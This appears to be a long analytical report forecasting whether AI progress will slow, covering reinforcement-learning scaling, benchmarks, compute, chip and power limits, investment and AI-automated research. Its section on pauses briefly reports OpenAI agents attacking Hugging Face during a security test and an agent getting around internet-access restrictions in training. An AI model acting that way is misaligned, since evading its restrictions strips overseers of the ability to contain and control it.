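Two other groups reached more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. On competition mathematics, the trained model then stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider mix of tasks. It solved some problems that the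 base model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest.

Short training on narrow tasks seems mostly to bring out abilities a model already has, while longer and more varied training can add new ones. The evidence comes from experiments on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and nobody outside the companies that build those can repeat the experiments at full scale.

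Even the pessimistic result allows a lot of progress, because greater reliability at each step lets agents complete longer tasks. Developers can also widen the range of what models can do by pretraining larger ones. Wiblin thinks this explains much of Claude Mythos's jump in ability, as the model was rumoured to be about five times the size of the previous Opus models. Reinforcement learning could then make a larger model reliable across its wider range.

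### The cost of a graded attempt

Patel's June essay gave another reason to expect a slowdown. When a task takes two hours, the model must work for two hours before the training program can check whether it succeeded, so longer tasks require more computation for each piece of feedback.

The philosopher Toby Ord put numbers on this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. He measured the lesson in bits, the unit of information. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning that it passed or failed conveys on average

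H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The maximum is one bit, when p is one half. At a success rate of 1% the average is only 0.08 bits, and a model that always fails learns nothing. Tasks at the limit of current ability can take more than a million tokens, so each million tokens yields less than one bit. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning now provides on the order of a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. He quotes Newman on what happens with projects that last a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

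In *How well does RL scale*, Ord argued that most of the gains from reinforcement learning came from models making good use of longer chains of thought, which cost money at every use. He therefore expected slower progress from larger training runs. Patel repeated Ord's estimate that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

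As a rough estimate, if the time horizon doubles every four months and the compute needed for an attempt rises in proportion, each attempt will need eight times as much compute after a year. Training compute grows only fourfold a year, so this constraint would halve the number of attempts developers could make each year. Ordinary gains in efficiency would be enough to offset it. If developers also became three times as efficient each year, the number of attempts would rise by half instead.

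By the spring of 2026, Patel was asking why the slowdown hadn't come and what the earlier reasoning had missed. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, he noted that progress had stayed fast and might even be speeding up, and he offered $20,000 in prizes for essays on this question and three others.

The programmer Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, suggests that developers waste much of their computation through mistakes. He cites a story that an early training run for GPT-4 added up many small numbers in a format too imprecise to give correct totals. Fixing such errors could save more computation than longer tasks use up. He also thinks agents may have improved through traits such as persistence and familiarity with their tools, which developers can instil without much computation. Finally, he suggests that progress may have slowed unnoticed,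 because people find it hard to judge something nearly as clever as they are. This last suggestion is less convincing, since the time horizon and Epoch's index don't depend on people's impressions.

Another answer to Ord, as Wiblin explains, is that developers also reward partial progress, whereas Ord assumes that each attempt is graded only pass or fail. A programming task may have dozens of tests, so one long attempt can teach a model many things. Wiblin reports that the density of this feedback seems to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. By July 2026 he had also concluded that longer thinking had contributed less to recent gains than many people believed, which weakens Ord's second argument.

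If dense feedback kept progress fast, progress should be slower on work that lacks it. Ord and Patel may have been right about how training works but wrong to expect the effect to appear first in software. Since tasks lengthen gradually, their cost alone would slow progress gradually.

### Whether a new method would arrive in time

Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that even if language models cannot acquire the missing abilities, needing a new method would not necessarily mean a long delay. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote, so Lindy's law gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

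Alexander was answering people who think AGI is too remote to worry about, and a 25% chance is enough to answer them. But it gives little support to the persistence assumption. If progress could continue only with a new method as important as the transformer, the same figures would imply a 75% chance that no such method arrives within three years.

But a smaller advance might be enough. The latest entry on his list is reasoning models in 2024, and by the same rule, another advance of that size has a 60% chance of arriving within three years. How strong the argument is therefore depends on how new the method has to be, and Lindy's law doesn't help determine that.

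The list is a weak basis for any estimate. It has six entries, and 43 years separate the second, in 1967, from the third, in 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1977 would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1987, 23 years too early. Alexander also chose the entries by looking back from today's language models, which leaves out methods that once seemed just as important but led nowhere, such as the hand-written expert systems of the 1980s. The dates are flexible too, since attention, the central component of the transformer, was already in use for machine translation in 2014.

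He expects new methods to come faster than Lindy's law suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. But as a field advances, maintaining the same pace of progress takes more researchers.

He also argues that the leading companies have no reason to risk money on alternatives while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling failed, he expects there would be a few months of confusion while they tried proposals they already had, and then progress would resume where it had stopped. They also have the computation to scale a new method at once, whereas it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT.

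The switch from pretraining to reasoning models in 2024 fits this account, and rumours of the new method had circulated long before OpenAI released it. But OpenAI was developing it while the old method still worked. If companies did ignore alternatives until scaling failed, they would have to start with ideas that nobody had tested at scale, and small tests don't reliably predict what works in large models. Patel points out that getting from GPT-4 to o1 took about two years, even though the idea of training models on checkable mathematics and code was simple. A delay that long would count as a drop-off if older methods could add little in the meantime.

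*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* estimates that developers took one year to make models ten times larger in 2025 and 2026, and will need two years for the next tenfold increase and four for the one after that. Nesov thinks each step might bring a similar amount of progress, unless a breakthrough such as strong continual learning arrives. Progress would then slow gradually, with its rate halving by 2028 and again by 2032.

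### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best historical case for expecting progress to drop off. In 2007, robotic cars completed a race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in a mock city. Companies then spent billions of dollars on the technology, but in 2023 Newman wrote that it still wasn't ready for widespread use, even though driverless cars had driven millions of miles.

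Rare situations caused much of the delay in self-driving cars. The cars had to cope with fire hoses, police officers directing traffic and faded lane markings. Pranksters stopped them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and one drove into wet concrete. Developers learn that such problems exist only after a car drives well enough to spend a long time on the road.

One measure of progress in self-driving cars shows something close to a drop-off. California required companies to report how often a human driver had to take over from the software. Google's cars, which became Waymo's, went 1,244 miles per takeover in 2015 and 5,128 in 2016, or about two doublings in a year. The figure barely rose in 2017, to 5,596, then reached 29,945 in 2020. That is an average of 0.64 doublings a year after 2016, slightly less than a third of the earlier rate. But a single year is a weak baseline, and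 the companies chose their own test roads and judged which takeovers to report.

The technology eventually spread. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020. Cruise, a rival, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026.

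The comparison with self-driving cars fits some kinds of AI work much better than others. A car that handles 99% of situations is still dangerous, but a coding agent that succeeds half the time can save a programmer hours if its failures are easy to spot. Agents can also practise on millions of programming tasks at once, while a car meets many rare situations only in traffic. Simulators help, but someone must first think of the situation to simulate. Self-driving is therefore a good guide to jobs where mistakes are serious and practice is slow, and it suggests that those jobs will have years between impressive demonstrations and wide use.

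The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks many jobs are like this. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, he argued that AI agents must learn to handle rare cases while doing real tasks in real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations might transfer to messier work. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer would count against his view. He said a reliable shopping agent built by a small team would also change his mind, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computation alone would make agents reliable.

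### How AI does on messy work

By mid-2026 there was some evidence of this kind, most of which Wiblin had collected. The most encouraging comes from GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks written by experienced members of 44 professions. In September 2025, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

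A simple program can't grade most of these tasks, so the improvement wasn't limited to work that is easy to check. It is probably smaller than it looks, because people graded the first round and AI models graded the later ones. It may also come less from transfer than from training data made to match the tests. The researcher Beren Millidge says companies have spent billions of dollars on such data. GDPval's tasks are short and clearly described, so it tests parts of jobs rather than whole jobs.

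Models do worse as the work becomes more like a job. AA-Briefcase tests whether models can complete a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands. Fable, the best model, met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. The AI Village gives groups of models practical goals. The models raised $2,000 for charity and organised a park event that 23 people attended, but they spent too much of their time planning.

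Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The AI managing the café hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. It also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés run by people also fail, so the losses alone are weak evidence that the AIs managed badly. It is more telling that the AI running the shop gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

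These trials show a low level of ability but give little evidence of how fast models are improving. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, gives a rough idea. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000, which models would reach in about nine more months if their results kept growing tenfold a year. But the best strategy is strange, since it involves persuading suppliers to provide stock almost free, and some newer models score worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically.

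According to Wiblin, one of the most important open questions is whether AI is improving faster on clean tasks or messy ones. No existing test measures both on the same scale. The answer bears on whether progress will drop off or slow gradually, because once models can do nearly all the clean tasks, any further progress will have to come from the messy ones. If AI is improving only a quarter as fast on messy tasks as on clean ones, overall progress could slow sharply at that point, but if it is improving half as fast, the slowdown would be moderate.

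## Whether money, chips and power can keep growing

Even if good ideas remain and current methods carry over to messy work, developers can keep up the recent pace only by multiplying their inputs every year, which they cannot do for long. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and in the third quarter they spent 84% more than a year earlier. If their spending kept growing by 80% a year, it would reach $7.7 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world economy.

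The known limits should start to slow the growth of compute around 2029, but the effect on AI progress would probably build up over several years. A sharp fall within twelve months would require a shock, such as a collapse in investment, a war over Taiwan or a long halt to training.

### Nesov's calculation

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) calculates how long training compute could keep growing. It tracks the largest sets of connected chips that companies use to train a single model.

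| Year | Chips in the system | Cost of the system | Compute for one model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 | not given | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, projected | not given | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030, projected | not given | $770 billion | not given |

These systems became about 160 times as fast between 2022 and 2026, which is 3.55 times a year. Cheaper computing accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year. Companies supplied the rest by spending more, and the cost of a system has been growing 2.35-fold a year. (Those two factors multiply to 3.3 because Nesov estimated them from 2024 to 2026 only.)

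Nesov thought a $140 billion system was borderline plausible for 2028, but that nobody would pay $770 billion for one in 2030 unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending stopped growing after 2028, compute would grow only 1.4-fold a year. It would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and repeating that growth would take another 22 years, until 2050. Compute would double only 27% as often as before.

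This calculation assumes that AI has no transformative commercial success by about 2029, that larger amounts of reinforcement learning bring no general new abilities, and that no other big advance arrives. Nesov did not particularly expect all three assumptions to hold, but could not confidently rule it out.

Commenters on the essay disputed the size and timing of the slowdown. One pointed out that Nvidia's profit on the chips makes up a large part of a data centre's price. If competition removed most of that profit, data centres with Nvidia chips would cost 30% to 60% less. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would take only 2.8 years off the 22 years. A quick fall in prices would also bring growth forward into the years before 2029, so the later slowdown would look sharper.

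Another commenter based an estimate on chip supply instead of budgets. The commenter expected AI chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year after the boom and chip efficiency to grow 1.2-fold, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. Nesov then allowed for spending to rise by about 10% a year, and the two agreed that compute would grow roughly 1.55-fold a year from 2028 to 2045, which is still only 35% of the old rate. Nesov added that the real path would be rougher, with a painful bust in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base.

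The commenter who raised Nvidia's profits also argued that AI progress lags behind compute, because companies need time to learn how to use a much larger system, and researchers keep finding better algorithms for a while on the hardware they have. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve even if companies froze hiring and compute. The earlier worked example of flat research effort gives a similar figure of 1.8 years.

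### Whether companies can afford it

Budgets have since grown faster than Nesov seems to have expected. In the 2025 discussion, Nesov estimated that the largest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year. For 2026, Fitzgerald lists $220 billion for Amazon, about $200 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and about $140 billion for Meta. A $140 billion training system in 2028 now looks affordable.

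Even the $770 billion system is less far-fetched than it was. Nesov assumes a company can put two years of its budget into one system, so this one would take $385 billion a year, or 1.75 times what Amazon is spending now. But these budgets also pay for the computers that serve customers, so no company could spend its whole budget on training.

The companies expect to spend more in 2027. Amazon has announced spending well above this year's $220 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a German analysis for investors. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That is about 60% more than the four companies' total for 2026, and the increase is smaller if the bank also counted other companies. So even by an optimistic estimate, spending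 would grow more slowly in 2027.

Revenue from AI has grown faster than spending. 80,000 Hours puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $100 billion a year, after growing 3-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold in 2026 up to the end of September. The clearest figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and that it made its first quarterly operating profit. Its net loss of $80.7 billion was mostly an accounting charge for the increased value of investors' rights to Anthropic shares.

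Customers kept paying more for each new model up to the middle of 2026, although the argument for a drop-off was partly that they would stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter but expects it to pick up again in the fourth. One slower quarter is too little to tell whether demand is levelling off.

Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on further growth. It has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for computing power, chips and data centres, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some are conditional, so the final bill could be lower. The full amount averages about $80 billion a year, while revenue in the second quarter was running at $46 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by about three quarters to cover this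 cost alone. That is a small rise by Anthropic's recent standards, but the agreements would be hard to pay for if growth stopped.

### Chips

Companies with enough money may still be unable to buy enough chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all of the leading AI chips. Until recently, it used its most advanced production lines mainly for mobile phone chips, so it could quickly make more AI chips by switching existing lines. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now take up about half of the capacity of these lines. After one more doubling, AI chips would fill them, and supply could grow only as fast as TSMC builds new plants.

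In May 2025, the commenter who modelled chip supply estimated AI's share of TSMC's leading production at 5% to 10%. Both figures are rough and may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that AI companies used up much of the spare capacity in about 18 months.

New chip plants need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. 80,000 Hours thinks that even with ASML at full capacity, world chip production might be able to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips becoming 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold growth recently. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five.

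Small signs of scarcity were already visible in 2026. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Google said it had more demand for its data centres than it could meet, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

80,000 Hours also gives a reason chip supply might do better than this. TSMC has spent only about $150 billion on plant and equipment in five years, less than Amazon is spending in one year. If AI brought in trillions of dollars, TSMC's customers could pay for much faster expansion. They would still have to wait for it, and that delay is the main point of an argument Epoch AI made in 2025.

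### Longer waits for each step

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly one year to an AI project's lead time, the time between planning the project and putting the finished model into use. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, upgrading a chip plant takes about two, and building a new plant takes four to five.

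Lead times matter because investors don't want to risk a thousandfold increase all at once. They would rather pay for one step, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide on the next. The longer each step takes, the later they can make that decision. At the old pace, OpenAI's computing hardware would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035. Average growth from 2025 until the trillion-dollar mark would then fall from 2.2-fold to 1.5-fold a year, or roughly half as many doublings per year.

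This slowdown is gradual because the waits lengthen bit by bit. It would also take time to affect training. Epoch thought companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving chips from other uses.

Companies have not been as patient as the argument assumes. Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years before it knows how much its customers will use. Builders can also work faster than usual; xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But companies that book early are committing money before they have evidence that it will pay off. If it doesn't, they will have committed far more by the time they find out, and they will have to cut back more abruptly.

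### Electricity and text

The largest training runs of 2025 drew more than 100 megawatts, and their demand for power has been growing 2.1-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that on this trend they would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Only the largest power plants produce that much. Developers can partly get around this by spreading one training run over several sites. They can also add power fairly quickly with solar panels and batteries, or with off-grid gas generators.

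The total electricity supply may be harder to expand. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales stay at their current level, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would raise that to 40%. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford two or three times the normal price. But they may lack permits, skilled workers and time to build.

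Text is also running short. Many leading models use a mixture of experts, a design that needs up to six times as much text for each parameter in use. Nesov estimated that a training system could make good use of 400 trillion tokens in 2026 and 1,400 trillion in 2028. Two open models released in 2025 were trained on 36 and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss, and up to fifteen times with some benefit. Repetition nearly covers the needs of 2026, but for 2028 developers would have to find 100 trillion tokens and repeat them 14 times.

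*AI in 2030* agrees that developers may use up public text before 2030, but does not expect this to stop compute from growing. Images, video and sound might increase the supply of data tenfold, though so far models learn less well from them than from text. Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage. Epoch cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training data for its R1 model. Text loses value gradually as it is repeated, so any remaining shortage would reduce the gains from pretraining gradually too.

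### The end of cheap reinforcement learning

Toby Ord also expected reinforcement learning to become too expensive. At first it used so little compute that developers could expand it almost for free. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between OpenAI's o1 and o3 raised the total cost of training by only about a tenth. But once reinforcement learning takes half of the compute, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as high, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. In October 2025 he thought the leading companies were close to that point.

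Ord estimated that early reasoning models thought for about 30 times as long as ordinary ones, which made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

Epoch's index kept rising at about its usual rate up to September 2026, even though reinforcement learning became the larger part of training that year. If these costs were the main limit on progress, progress should have slowed. Longer thinking hasn't ruined the companies' finances either. Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times what it had been a year earlier, but it fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, so customers were evidently willing to pay for the extra thinking.

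Ord was right that developers could take the cheap increase only once, so any slowdown in training compute will now affect reinforcement learning directly.

### Sharp drop or gradual slowdown

Figures in *AI in 2030* imply another limit on training, which is the share of the world's AI computing capacity that one run can use. That capacity has been growing about 2.3-fold a year, but the compute for the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold, so those runs take a larger share each year. One of the largest used about 2.5% of the world's capacity in 2025. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 20% in 2028 and 80% in 2030. No single company is likely to control that much, so growth in training compute will probably have to slow before then, even if growth in chip production doesn't.

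The last column of this table shows the new growth rate of compute as a share of the old rate, with both measured in doublings per year.

| Limit | Old growth per year | New growth per year | Share of the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stops growing (Nesov) | 3.55× | 1.4× | 27% |
| Spending grows 10% a year (Nesov and a commenter) | 3.55× | 1.55× | 35% |
| Too few lithography machines (80,000 Hours) | about 4× | 1.5× | 29% |
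| Training can't take a larger share of chips (figures from Epoch AI) | about 4.5× | 2.3× | 55% |
| Longer lead times (Epoch AI) | 2.2× | 1.5× | 53% |

Two of these limits would push the growth of compute below a third of its old rate, which is the threshold for a drop-off. But progress also depends on algorithms. If compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year while algorithms kept getting three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow at 61% of its old rate. If algorithmic progress also halved over the next two or three years because researchers had too little compute for experiments, the figure would fall to 37%. If AI abilities follow effective compute, their progress would slow greatly, but the slowdown would take several years and stop just short of the threshold.

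Growth in compute would also slow gradually, because companies keep their old chips. In the next example, spending has been growing by 80% a year and each dollar buys 40% more compute every year, so the stock of compute has been growing 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how fast the stock grows after spending changes, if no chips wear out.

| Spending from now on | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
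| Keeps growing by 80% a year | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Stays flat | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| Halves at once, then stays flat | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× |

If spending stayed flat, the stock's growth rate would fall to 66% of its old value in the first year and to 47% in the third. Even if companies halved their spending overnight, the stock would still grow at 38% of its old rate. Companies would have to cut spending by about 57% to bring growth below a third of its old rate within a year.

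The ordinary limits on money, chips and power imply a gradual slowdown. Compute growth would start to slow around 2028 to 2030, and AI progress would be clearly slower by about 2031 or 2032. Epoch's essay on lead times expected compute growth to slow soon, while its report *AI in 2030* found no compelling reason for current trends to stop before 2030. The report was commissioned by Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the answer. But the report's findings fit the events of 2026 better than the essay's, since spending and revenue both grew faster than before.

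### A loss of confidence among investors

Investors could cause a faster slowdown than any shortage of chips. Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for their data centres out of their own profits, so they could ignore nervous shareholders. But in the third quarter of 2026, Google, Amazon and Meta each spent more cash than they took in, Business Standard reports. Of the four largest spenders, only Microsoft did not. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is seeking $95 billion. Bank of America estimates that the largest companies will spend $163 billion more than they take in during 2027.

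They therefore depend on outside investors, who have become less willing to fund them. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their third-quarter results. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027.

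None of this has reduced spending yet. The four companies' combined plans for 2026 fell by at most $5 billion between July and October, and Microsoft's late deliveries explain the drop. Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so it could keep going for some time without new investors.

The internet boom of the late 1990s gives some idea of how bad a bust could be. Nesov notes that its largest projects cost $19–26 billion in 2025 money, and that 25 years later the richest companies could afford only three or four times as much per year. Many of the companies that led the boom did not grow afterwards. A similar bust in AI could easily cut spending by more than half. If spending halved, effective compute would at first still grow at about 65% of its old rate, provided training compute slowed in proportion to the stock and algorithms kept improving. Progress would drop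 off only after a deeper cut or a year or two of under-resourced research.

Investors might also lose confidence for reasons that have little to do with AI. Khaleej Times lists higher borrowing costs and rising bond yields among the causes of the autumn sell-off. But investors might instead leave because new models had stopped improving enough to sell. In that case, slower research progress would have caused the financial crash, and the crash would slow progress further.

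### War over Taiwan

A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's plants and stop the supply of new AI chips. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance of an invasion before 2030. 80,000 Hours expects progress to continue for a while on chips companies have already installed. It also thinks new plants in the United States could restore some supply within a couple of years. A war might also lead governments to invest heavily in AI.

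A halt in compute growth is one of the few events that could produce a drop-off within a year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow at 44% of its old rate. If research effort also stayed flat, the earlier worked example implies that this figure would fall to 29% after a year, which is below the threshold. If the rate of algorithmic progress instead takes two or three years to halve, as Nesov's commenter guessed, the figure after a year would be about a third.

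### Pauses and regulation

Companies have also begun to interrupt their own training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in another training run got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready in time for Hong's tests on Epoch's office tasks.

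Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic also disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and international cooperation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to control its pace. So far, AI companies have made few firm commitments to slow down. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

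The US government has not required anyone to slow down. The Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. An international agreement to limit training could slow progress very quickly, but by the autumn of 2026 the United States and China had agreed only to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks.

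Pauses of a few weeks are too short to count as a drop-off. A pause of several years would be long enough, but its cause would not support the drop-off assumption. The 2026 pauses happened because models were becoming harder to contain, which is nearly the opposite of research no longer producing advances.

If AI progress slows, forecasters could look for the cause by checking how much each unit of compute still improves models. If a pause, a war or a lack of money is holding AI back, each experiment should still improve models about as much as before, and progress should recover when the obstacle goes away. It might even exceed the old trend for a time, because researchers would have untested ideas saved up. If researchers have instead run out of productive ideas, extra compute will bring little improvement, and companies will stop competing for it. Chips would then become cheap and data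 centres would stand partly empty. In late 2026, Google still had more customers for its data centres than it could serve.

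## Whether AI research by AI can offset a slowdown

If growth in compute slows around 2029, AI systems could partly make up for it by doing more AI research. METR thinks this is already happening at Anthropic. It attributes most of a rough doubling in the company's pace of progress to AI, though Anthropic's computing power was also growing quickly at the time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the feedback from better AI to faster AI research must be for progress to keep going without more staff or chips. Going by its figures, the feedback has been a little over half that strong. At that strength, it would spread a slowdown over more years but not prevent it.

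### The condition for self-sustaining progress

In the earlier model of research, algorithmic efficiency A grows at the rate g = θ × S^λ × A^(−β), where S is research effort. While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire and equip them. Now suppose that AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A. Writing S = cA, where c is a constant, gives

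g = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

- If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises.
- If they are equal, A drops out and growth holds steady.
- If λ is smaller than β, growth slows down.

Growth speeds up when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, uses the same condition.

Forethought illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second case the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

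Feedback can matter even if AI does only part of the research. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by φ%. The exponent in the formula then becomes λφ − β, and the strength of the feedback is λφ/β. Progress sustains itself when the strength is 1 and accelerates when it is higher. The table uses the earlier example, in which β is 0.5 and efficiency initially triples every year, and assumes that companies add no staff or chips.

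| Strength of feedback | Rate after 1 year | Rate after 3 years | Time until rate falls to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% of the starting rate | 38% | 3.6 years |
| 0.3 | 72% | 46% | 5.2 years |
| 0.6 | 82% | 60% | 9.1 years |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | never |
| 1.3 | 120% | 198% | never |

Feedback well below the self-sustaining level can therefore delay a slowdown by years. If staff and chips keep growing, feedback with a strength of 0.6 also eventually makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be with the same growth but no feedback.

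### Tasks that AI cannot do

The feedback weakens if AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and becomes ten times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time. Output rises to only about 1.8 times its old level, and even instant coding would raise it only to twice that level. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

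Anthropic has run into this limit. By the company's own count, its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though lines of code are a poor measure of research output. People still had to review the code, and that became the new constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI can learn to review code too, and each task it takes over raises the limit on how much AI can speed up research. If 90% of the work becomes ten times faster, output rises 5.3 times. Most of the benefit therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest. Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that a researcher's job is full of messy details that have little to do with writing code or reasoning about results. He expects the job to be about as hard to automate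 as remote work in general.

### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into experiments, and only 10% into final training runs. If the number of chips stops growing, millions of AI researchers could end up waiting for the same chips.

Economists often assume that a company spends its money efficiently, in which case each input's share of the cost shows how much output depends on it. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. By this rough calculation, doubling the supply of AI researchers without adding chips would raise research effort by only 26%, and r would have to be above 3 for progress to sustain itself. Forethought's best guess for r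 is 1 to 4 when hardware is growing, so the condition might hold but probably doesn't.

The calculation leaves out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought adds that a large AI workforce could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and analyse each result in more depth. It could also concentrate on prompts and tools, which take little compute to test. With these workarounds, Forethought thinks r could still be above 1 on fixed hardware, though its range of 0.5 to 2 also includes values below 1, at which progress would fizzle out.

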